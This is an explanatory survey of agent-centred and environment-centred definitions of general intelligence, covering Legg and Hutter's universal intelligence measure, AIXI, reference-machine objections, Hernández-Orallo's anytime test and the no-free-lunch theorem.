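# Agent-centred and environment-centred definitions of general intelligence

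## Two ways to define general intelligence

General intelligence is intelligence that applies to many kinds of problem. Psychologists use the term for people, whose scores on different mental tests tend to be positively correlated. Computer scientists use it for machines, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the stated goal of companies such as OpenAI. Neither field has an agreed definition, but most proposals are of two broad kinds. Some define general intelligence by the agent's internal features, such as its architecture, faculties or way of learning. Others define it by the range of problems the agent can handle, regardless of how it works internally.

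People who agree on everything a machine does can still disagree about whether it is intelligent if they define intelligence differently. Suppose a machine never learns but already has a method for every job it will ever meet, from translation to tax returns to house wiring, and spare methods in case one fails. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, call such a system a "Resilient Expert". They model it on the bee, which navigates by landmarks, by the sun, by polarised light on overcast days and by a running record of its own speed and direction. A bee has such backups only for navigation, but they think a system could have them in every domain. If general intelligence is success over a wide range of problems, the machine has it. The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defends a different definition, in which intelligence is the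 capacity of a system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" and its opposite is "having a constant and invariant ability". By Wang's definition, the machine has no intelligence.

Disputes about real systems have taken the same form. In 2023 Microsoft researchers wrote that the language model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people who argued over this claim largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as AGI. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is possible, near or already here to people using different definitions without saying so.

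### The vocabulary

Stating the two kinds of definition exactly requires a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The example of a robot in a maze is enough to introduce these terms.

The robot is the agent: it receives observations and chooses actions. Its sensors register whether there is a wall ahead, to the left and to the right, and it can step forward, turn left or turn right. The maze is the environment, which responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. Here the reward is 1 when the robot reaches its charging point, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, write the exchange as a history

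$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 \ldots$$

where $o$, $r$ and $a$ stand for observation, reward and action. A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each possible next action for every history. "Keep your right hand on the wall" is a policy, and so is "explore, draw a map, then take the shortest known route". Nothing in this framework depends on how the robot or the maze works inside.

A task is an environment together with whatever earns reward in it, so moving the charging point makes a new task out of the same corridors. A task distribution is a set of tasks with a weight for each. Suppose the set holds two mazes. In one, all the walls join up, and the right-hand rule always leads to the charging point. In the other, the charging point stands beside a detached block in the middle, and a robot that follows the outer wall circles for ever without reaching it. If the joined maze has a weight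 of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the right-hand rule scores 0.8. Swap the weights and it scores 0.2, though nobody has touched the robot. In general, if $w(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$ and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect there, the overall score is

$$\sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Legg and Hutter's own measure, universal intelligence, is a sum of this form over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

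A prior is what the agent assumes or has built in before it gains experience of a task. The robot's prior might be a complete floor plan, the right-hand rule, or only the assumption that walls stay where they are.

### The two kinds, stated exactly

On an environment-centred definition, generality is success over a specified range of environments or tasks, however the agent achieves it. The score depends only on the agent's policy and the task distribution, so two agents with the same policy receive the same score even if one reasons and the other does not. The same agent can also become more or less general if the range changes.

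An agent-centred definition bases generality on the agent's inner workings or capacities, such as a faculty of abstraction or a way of learning. Success is then only evidence of generality, and sometimes poor evidence. Two agents with the same policy can differ in generality, and an agent can fail without becoming any less general. Wang accepts this openly and counts the attempt to adapt as adaptation, whatever the result. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past has therefore adapted, even if its future turns out to be different.

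Much of the disagreement is about whether "intelligence" should refer to an agent's capacities or to the success they produce. Legg and Hutter use it for the success, because any list of the capacities behind it would depend on the tasks and might omit some that humans lack. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that successful adaptation is more a result of intelligence than a definition of it. For example, tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, but few people would call them intelligent for that.

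Researchers in this field have not agreed on the labels "agent-centred" and "environment-centred", which are applied to their work from outside. Crosby and Shevlin do call Wang's definition "agent-centric", but Wang's own classification has five types. Wang describes an agent by the sequences of its percepts, internal states and actions, and classifies definitions by which of these must be similar in a machine and a human.

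| Wang's type | What the machine must share with a human | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Percepts, internal states and actions, as in a simulated brain | Agent-centred |
| Behaviour | Percepts and actions, as in the Turing test | Environment-centred |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | Environment-centred |
| Function | Separate functions such as planning or learning | Mostly agent-centred |
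| Principle | One rule from lifelong experience to lifelong behaviour | Depends on the principle |

In the last row, Wang puts Hutter's theory of optimal agents beside his own definition by adaptation, since both are attempts to find a single principle behind intelligent behaviour. The grouping is awkward because Hutter's principle is to obtain as much reward as possible, while Wang's is to make the best use of too little knowledge and time, whether or not that brings reward.

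### Distinctions that cut across this one

Environment-centred and agent-centred definitions can each count both the ability to do tasks and the ability to learn them. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns fast but makes mistakes an adult would avoid, is as intelligent as an adult. They treat this as a question of time scale, meaning how soon the agent must cope. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) draws a similar contrast between two historical conceptions of intelligence, as a collection of task-specific skills, which Chollet associates with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and as a general ability to acquire new ones. A policy covers the agent's whole history, so it already includes any learning. The map-drawing robot follows the same policy on its first run and its tenth, although it takes a different route. An environment-centred definition can therefore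 reward learning by including tasks the agent has never met. An agent-centred definition can also give credit for what an agent already knows, as the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon's did in 1921: "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed." Chollet's own measure, skill gained relative to priors and experience, is agent-centred because it requires facts about what the system started with, which its policy alone does not reveal.

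Both agent-centred and environment-centred definitions can be based on humans or not. Brain simulation is an agent-centred goal with a human model, while Wang's definition is agent-centred and mentions no human trait. Legg and Hutter's environment-centred measure does not refer to people, but the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's "employment test", also environment-centred, measures the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes two current definitions that use people as the standard. One is environment-centred and requires a system to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. The other, from Hendrycks and colleagues, is agent-centred and tests ten domains of human cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception.

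Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, points out that "intelligence" can mean either observed behaviour or an inner capacity, and that people move from the first to the second by treating a pattern of behaviour as a thing inside that supposedly causes it. Molière's joke about the sleeping potion that works by its "dormitive principle" has the same circularity. This is a fair warning to anyone who posits a faculty with no evidence for it beyond the successes it is meant to explain. Environment-centred definitions also describe a capacity, success across a range of environments, but they specify it by its results rather than its mechanism. A robot that is switched off still has an expected score in every maze, because the score concerns what it would do there if switched on.

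### Mixed definitions

Many definitions combine the two kinds. The psychologist Dean Simonton describes intelligence as a set of cognitive capacities, including memory and problem solving, that lets an individual adapt and thrive in any given environment. Peter Voss, an AI researcher, requires both domain-independent skills and the wide range of knowledge that those skills make it possible to acquire. Chen's proposal combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

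Crosby and Shevlin argue for a mixed definition. They keep Wang's emphasis on insufficient knowledge and resources, but they also want task complexity and task-solving ability to count, since otherwise the definition would exclude the Resilient Expert. A mixed definition fits ordinary usage better than either pure kind, but it needs a rule for systems that have only one of success and adaptation. The Resilient Expert succeeds without adapting, and "some prominence for both" does not yet determine whether it counts as generally intelligent.

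### Four test cases

Four simpler cases put pressure on the definitions at different points.

A chess engine plays chess better than any person and does nothing else. Chollet explains why the same skill would be stronger evidence of general intelligence in a human. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to acquire skills, whereas a program may play well because of its designers' intelligence.

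A giant lookup table is a policy written out in full, with an action listed for every possible history. Its only operation is to find the entry for the current history. Nobody could build a useful one. For the maze robot, with eight possible wall readings and three actions, the twentieth move alone would need more than $10^{27}$ entries. Philosophers value the table because it could match any agent's choices over a finite period without sharing any of that agent's internal workings.

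The quick learner knows little and fails at nearly everything on its first day, but after a few attempts at an unfamiliar game it plays well, and then does the same with the next game. Young children are the natural but imperfect example. The psychologist Alison Gopnik notes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the flexibility that makes them fast learners also makes them poor long-term planners.

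The last case is a person in an environment where human abilities fail. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses. A person who had to solve the same problems by smell alone would start to fail, even though their mind had not changed. Crosby and Shevlin describe milder versions, which they call "Fragile Geniuses", such as a brilliant composer who cannot reliably find food or clothing. They add that most people are fragile in this way and would struggle to get food or treat an injury without the culture and technology around them.

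### The term AGI and the collection of definitions

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud's definition already combined agent-centred and environment-centred criteria. It covered systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

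The phrase spread only after it was coined a second time. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) records. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, gave that name to the whole field. It suited researchers who felt that projects like the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed AI too far. Others disliked it, including Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" for everyone else's work. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says one of the term's strengths is its echo of the "g factor", the general factor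 that psychologists infer from correlations among test scores. He considers the word "general" one of its weaknesses, because no real system is good at everything.

The g factor is an agent-centred idea, whereas Legg and Hutter arrived at an environment-centred definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and group statements, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many of the psychologists define intelligence as something inside the person. Arthur Jensen calls it "a general factor that runs through all types of performance", and L. L. Thurstone calls it a capacity for abstraction that works by inhibiting impulses. The AI researchers tend to define it by results, as in Goertzel's "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". Legg and Hutter drew three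 recurring features from these definitions. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one definition, in which intelligence is how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention learning or understanding. They regard both as implicit because they enable an agent to succeed so widely. This is more a choice about the definition than a finding of the survey, since it treats the faculties many psychologists had called intelligence as causes of it. The definition did not produce a consensus. In a later survey of researchers and engineers by Monett and Lewis, which Chen cites, Wang's definition did best of nine, and 56% of respondents agreed with it. Legg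 and Hutter's definition also does not specify what counts as "a wide range", and any score based on it needs a definite set of environments and a weight for each.

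## Success averaged over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment a computer could simulate. Their formula for universal intelligence combines an agent's scores in all these environments, using a rule to weight each one.

### The score in one environment

Legg and Hutter illustrate the exchange between agent and environment with a coin game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, then sees the coins and collects a dollar if the guess was right. The environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation (here the coins) and reward (the dollar) after any history. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins might be biased, a better policy is to keep count and change the guess if one side comes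 up much more often.

Comparing two agents in the same environment requires a decision about time. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to multiply a reward $i$ steps ahead by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent effectively plans about 20 steps ahead, and for any fixed $\gamma$ some task needs a longer view. Legg and Hutter did not want a measure with an adjustable setting. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the value of a policy is simply its expected total:

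$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1.$$

Any preference for early or late reward is then part of the environment.

### The set of environments and their weights

The largest set of environments would contain every possible rule for producing observations and rewards. Most of these rules have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Legg and Hutter therefore keep only the computable ones. Only an environment's probabilities have to be computable, not its outcomes, so games of chance qualify. Legg and Hutter also argue that no known law of physics falls outside the set.

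Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. For this reason, Legg and Hutter deny that the no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes equal weights, applies to their measure. They base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that use Occam's razor to do better on average, so simple environments must have more weight.

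They say "on average" because good reasoning can fail in a particular case. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the first twelve notes, but at the thirteenth it gets the player shot. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "No" and survived. A score from that one game would favour the less intelligent player, but a weighted average over all environments should not.

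*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. If the score is used to forecast how well an agent will do in practice, its accuracy depends on the assumption that the agent will mostly meet simple environments.

To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes a chosen universal computer $\mathcal{U}$, the reference machine, print $x$:

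$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}.$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. The computable environments can be numbered, and $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$'s number in the list. Each extra bit halves the weight, which gives a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. With $E$ for the set of environments, universal intelligence is

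$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Legg and Hutter use a kind of machine on which no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

An environment can be complex without being difficult. One with an intricate structure may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every policy then succeeds in it, but its weight is small because its $K$ is high.

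### No reference to the agent's interior

The formula represents the agent only by its policy, $\pi$. Legg and Hutter write that their definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". A giant lookup table therefore gets the same score as the agent whose choices it copies. They accept this, and do not care whether a successful machine is clever or "absurdly inefficient".

IBM's chess engine Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one environment with a small weight and fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, picks that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Small improvements raise the learner's score. With a memory of its previous action, it can also do well in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. If it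 plans two rewards ahead, it can learn to climb a playground slide. In round $k$, resting at the bottom of the slide gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ and climbing gives none, but sliding down gives $2^{-k}$, so an agent that looks only at the next reward never climbs.

Legg and Hutter suggest that a person may not score that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

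The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter consider the resource limit in Wang's definition either unnecessary, since every real system has limits, or wrong. In their view, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Fast learning still raises the score, because an agent collects less reward while it is making mistakes.

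### Goals as part of the environment

The formula represents goals only through rewards, and the agent's single fixed aim is to collect whatever reward the environment offers. Animal trainers similarly use treats to teach an animal a trick they cannot explain to it.

Legg and Hutter admit that having the environment issue the reward is artificial. The physical universe does not issue rewards, and the pain a person feels on touching something hot arises inside the person. But an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues the reward. They include this system in the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

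*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that the theory does not need rewards. Its environments produce only observations, and a utility function assigns a value to each complete history. An optimal policy still exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that histories have nearly the same value if they agree for long enough. If each agent has its own utility function, the goal belongs to the agent, and a score for success depends on that function as well as the agent's policy. This makes the definition less purely environment-centred.

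### AIXI

In 2000, before the measure existed, Hutter proposed AIXI, the agent that maximises universal intelligence. Chen counts AIXI among the earliest attempts to define intelligence universally. Legg and Hutter later derived their formula for the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed with AIXI at the top.

AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, each with a prior probability set by its complexity. After every observation and reward, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them well and lowers the probability of the rest. This method extends Solomonoff induction, a general method of predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, calculated over all the ways events could continue and assuming it makes the best later choices in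 each case.

If $\xi$ stands for the weighted mixture of all the environments, AIXI is the policy with the highest value in $\xi$. A policy's value in the mixture equals the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments, and that sum is its universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = V^{\pi}_{\xi}, \qquad \pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}.$$

AIXI therefore has the highest possible score by construction, provided that its prior and the measure use the same weights.

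No computer can run AIXI or calculate an exact score. To find the shortest program for something, one would have to know whether any shorter program eventually produces it. Some shorter programs run for ever, and no general method can identify which.

A program can approximate some incomputable quantities in the limit, which means that it prints estimates that eventually settle on the right value, even though nobody can tell when they have done so. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI in its standard form cannot be approximated even in this way. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and it is very hard to establish whether they do. Another is that, for an agent with an unlimited future, the usual definition of value assumes that the interaction never ends. A modified agent avoids both problems by using a step-by-step definition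 of value and accepting any action within a small margin of the best, and a program can approximate its choices in the limit.

Neither this method nor the better-known AIXI*tl* is practical. AIXI*tl* looks for the provably best policy among programs of limited length and running time, but according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it does not converge to AIXI as those limits rise. The same work treats AIXI as a description of ideal behaviour, not as a plan for building a machine. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the approximations are still informative because they suggest that universal intelligence is a continuous score that rises with computing power and data if the algorithm is right.

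### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, while agent B earns half the reward in all three.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | $K$ reversed | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.031 |
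| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Third | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

With the original complexities, A scores 0.25 and B scores $0.5 \times (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.031)$, or about 0.20, so the specialist beats the agent that copes everywhere. With the complexities reversed, A falls to about 0.03 while B stays at 0.20, although only the weights have changed, as with the two mazes.

Complexities can change in this way because $K$ depends on the reference machine. A computer with a built-in instruction for the first environment might run it with a two-bit program, while another computer needs five bits. The reference-machine objection to universal intelligence is that the theory gives no reason to choose one computer over the other.

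The invariance theorem limits how much $K$ can vary between universal machines. Any universal machine can simulate any other by first running a translation program, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to an environment's complexity. That length is the same for every environment. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a translator of $c$ bits can change weights by a factor of up to $2^c$. In the toy example, no complexity changed by more than 3 bits, but A's score still fell to an eighth of its original value. With a 100-bit translator, the factor could be about $10^{30}$.

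The choice of machine matters much less when the task is only to predict a sequence. The number of mistakes Solomonoff induction makes on a computable sequence of bits is at most proportional to the sequence's complexity, so a poor choice of machine adds a bounded number of mistakes. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because it sees the results only of the actions it tries, and a bad initial assumption can keep it from ever trying the action that would prove the assumption wrong.

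### Leike and Hutter's results

Leike and Hutter proved a series of theorems about this weakness in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They discount future rewards and use a slightly larger set of environments than the 2007 definition.

Their main device is the "dogmatic prior". Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing". Now imagine an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but pays nothing for ever once the agent departs from it. The new mixture gives most of the weight to $\nu$:

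$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate prior for AIXI. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative probabilities. Deviating from $\pi$ can earn reward only if the agent is not in $\nu$, and the probability of that is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Rewards are at most 1, so the expected value of deviating is below $\varepsilon$. AIXI with this prior will therefore follow $\pi$ as long as the expected value of doing so exceeds $\varepsilon$. If $\pi$ predicts a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, AIXI does too, which is worse than random guessing.

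Several results about universal intelligence follow:

- AIXI with a prior from one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another.
- For any version of AIXI, some choice of weights gives it a score of at most $\varepsilon$ while other policies reach at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Nearly all the weight goes to an environment that pays nothing for ever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the full reward for ever otherwise.
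- Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.
- If only the first $m$ steps count, there is a machine on which all policies score the same. It scrambles the agent's actions with a hidden key, and since all keys are equally likely, the choice of action makes no difference.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point more simply. With a suitable reference machine, an agent's performance in any one environment we choose can determine its whole score, to within an arbitrarily small margin.

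Leike and Hutter also show that a finite lookup table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI without having to learn anything. Because of discounting, rewards after some step $k$ add almost nothing to the score, so a table of AIXI's first $k$ actions can get as close to AIXI's score as desired if $k$ is large enough.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal for any choice of reference machine, meaning that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever a rival policy would act differently, some computable environment gives reward for ever after the original policy's choice and never after the rival's. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine.

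More exploration can make AIXI less dependent on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe another exploring agent, BayesExp, that eventually performs well on average in any computable environment, but it has to take actions that it calculates are probably very harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't change the weights in $\Upsilon$, which still come from a reference machine, so an agent that explores well can still score badly if that machine is unfavourable.

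These theorems use reference machines designed to produce strange scores. They prove that "universal intelligence" has no definite value until someone chooses a reference machine, but they do not show that an ordinary one would produce strange scores.

### Natural reference machines

Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine could alter the ranking of agents. They proposed allowing only simple machines, for example by limiting the number of states and symbols, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also mentions picking the universal machine with the fewest states. These rules would exclude many contrived machines, but they rely on a particular way of counting a machine's parts.

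Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without such a choice. He proposed letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with short translators more likely than long ones, and seeing which machines came up most often in the long run. Leike and Hutter call the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful", because no stable long-run distribution exists.

Another suggestion is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter reply that this moves the problem to the choice of standard. The restriction would also probably admit some bad machines, judging by their figures. When $\varepsilon$ is a thousandth, the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the translator must describe the ordinary machine, $\varepsilon$ and the favoured policy, and a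 policy like "do nothing" has a very short description.

The most direct evidence comes from *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which Legg wrote with Joel Veness. They turned the formula into a working test by generating random programs on a simple universal machine for BF, a minimal programming language, and running agents in the resulting environments. The test gave sensible results on the first machine they tried, and minor changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. They acknowledge that one machine is a single data point. The results are some evidence that sensible machines are not rare, though slight variants of BF are hardly independent.

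Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the bias towards simple environments would remain. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance in the rest almost completely determines the score. A single environment of complexity 100 has a weight of about $10^{-30}$. An agent could therefore fail at nearly everything people find demanding and lose very little of its score. Legg and Hutter expect an agent with a very high score to do reasonably well in many complex environments, since it must be good at finding patterns. That is plausible for agents that learn, but it does not hold for a table of memorised actions.

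### Bennett's objection

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, thinks Leike and Hutter's results reveal a mistake about software in general. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) distinguishes a program $f_1$, an interpreter $f_2$ that runs it and a reality $f_3$, which includes the agent's body. Success depends on all three, $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. The same program can succeed with one interpreter and fail with another, so calling the program alone intelligent is subjective. Prediction avoids this problem because changing the interpreter adds only a limited number of errors, but once the agent acts, its perception of success may not match reality. Bennett calls the separation of software from hardware "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind from body.

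Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, adds that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal by Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter's result is slightly weaker. They prove exact optimality only for agents with a finite lifetime. For other agents, they prove that any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to optimal. Bennett also extends the charge of subjectivity to Chollet's measure, which uses Kolmogorov complexity too.

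Bennett's objection is strongest against claims about programs, including the claim that AIXI is the best possible one. It is weaker against universal intelligence, because the formula scores policies, and a policy already includes the hardware's effect on how the software behaves. If two robots run the same program on different hardware and behave differently, they have different policies, and the formula scores them separately. The measure does depend on a machine, through its weights.

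*Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) treats the agent as part of its environment, with no interpreter between them, and replaces simplicity with "weakness". Among the sets of rules that fit past examples of a task, an agent should choose the least specific, because those rules are compatible with the widest range of other tasks. Weakness is computable if the vocabulary for describing tasks is finite. In experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing rules by weakness rather than simplicity improved the rate of correct generalisation by 110% to 500%. However, Bennett's proof that weakness is the best guide assumes a fixed vocabulary and gives every task expressible in it the same probability. A different vocabulary would produce a different set of tasks, so the choice of vocabulary plays a similar role to the choice of reference machine, which Bennett's approach no longer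 requires.

### The anytime intelligence test

Universal intelligence is a definition, not a test, because nobody can run an agent forever in infinitely many environments. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a test on similar principles in the late 1990s. This C-test asks people or machines to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and it grades each item by a formal measure of complexity. The measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. Each item has one answer much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of reference machine matters less. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the test-taker only watches a sequence and never acts on anything.

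Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, combined the C-test's practicality with Legg and Hutter's interactive environments. They wanted a test for any system, biological or artificial, at any speed and any level of ability. They also wanted it to be an anytime test, meaning one that can be stopped at any time and still give a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

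A short test includes few environments, so each one needs to be informative. In many computable environments, the agent's actions have no effect, or have one only after an enormous delay. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments that distinguish between agents, react immediately and have balanced expected scores, so that results from different environments can be combined fairly. They also require a computable complexity measure.

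The test begins with very simple environments and adjusts their complexity to how well the agent does. Versions that take time into account also adjust the speed of interaction. The result is closer to a measure of the level of difficulty the agent can reach than to an average over all environments, and complex environments count for more than in Legg and Hutter's formula. This partly answers the objection about simple environments. The choice of machine still matters. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the test measures general intelligence only if unbiased universal machines generate the environments. With a narrower set, it measures a narrower ability. For example, if actions affect rewards but not observations, it tests sequence prediction but not planning.

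Researchers later built a prototype and gave the same exercises to people and to some classic reinforcement learning programs, with an interface adapted to each. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) report in *On the universality of cognitive tests* that people did not clearly beat the programs. Their possible explanations include that the prototype did not adapt to the agent, used simple patterns and a limited range of environments, and had no social element. They conclude that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". Their conclusion depends on the assumption that people are more intelligent than those programs, so they are using humans to check a measure that was supposed to need no human standard. Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might not score much higher.

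## Can any agent be general? The no-free-lunch argument

Universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. If every problem had the same weight, all agents would have the same average score, including one that acts at random. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search algorithms in 1997 and called the result the no-free-lunch theorem. AI researchers including François Chollet and Yann LeCun have since used it to argue that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence.

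### The theorem

Three closed boxes can each be empty or contain a coin, so there are eight ways to fill them. A searcher may open two boxes, and may look into the first before choosing the second. One searcher works from left to right. Another opens the middle box first, then the left one if it found a coin or the right one if it didn't. Both find at least one coin in six of the eight cases. So does any other searcher, because the contents of the first box give no information about the other two.

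Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the same for any finite set of places to look and any finite set of values to find there. A problem is a function $f$ that assigns a value to each point. An algorithm chooses its next point using the points and values it has already seen. After $m$ points, a performance measure $\Phi$ grades the values found, for instance by taking the best one. For any two algorithms $A$ and $B$, the expected grades add up to the same total over all possible problems:

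$$\sum_{f} \mathbf{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, A) = \sum_{f} \mathbf{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, B).$$

Hill climbing, which moves to the highest neighbouring point, is therefore no better on average at finding high values than an algorithm that always moves downhill, and neither beats random search. An algorithm that does better than random search on some problems must do worse by the same total amount on the others.

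The theorem does not count repeat visits to a point or the time an algorithm needs to compute its next point. It also assumes finite sets, a condition that any digital computer meets. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorem holds except in a few extreme cases.

The most important assumption is that every problem counts equally. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that all algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems exactly when shuffling any problem's values among its points always produces another problem in the set. Maps of real landscapes do not form such a set, because neighbouring points usually have similar heights and shuffling the heights would produce maps that match no real landscape. Hill climbing can therefore have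 an advantage on maps. Igel and Toussaint report that a negligible share of possible sets meet the condition, and that the sets people care about in practice probably don't.

### Eight sequences

Similar theorems apply to prediction. Suppose a predictor has to guess each bit of a three-bit sequence before it appears. The table gives the number of correct guesses for three predictors, all of which start by guessing 0.

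| Sequence | Always guess 0 | Repeat the last bit | Expect a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
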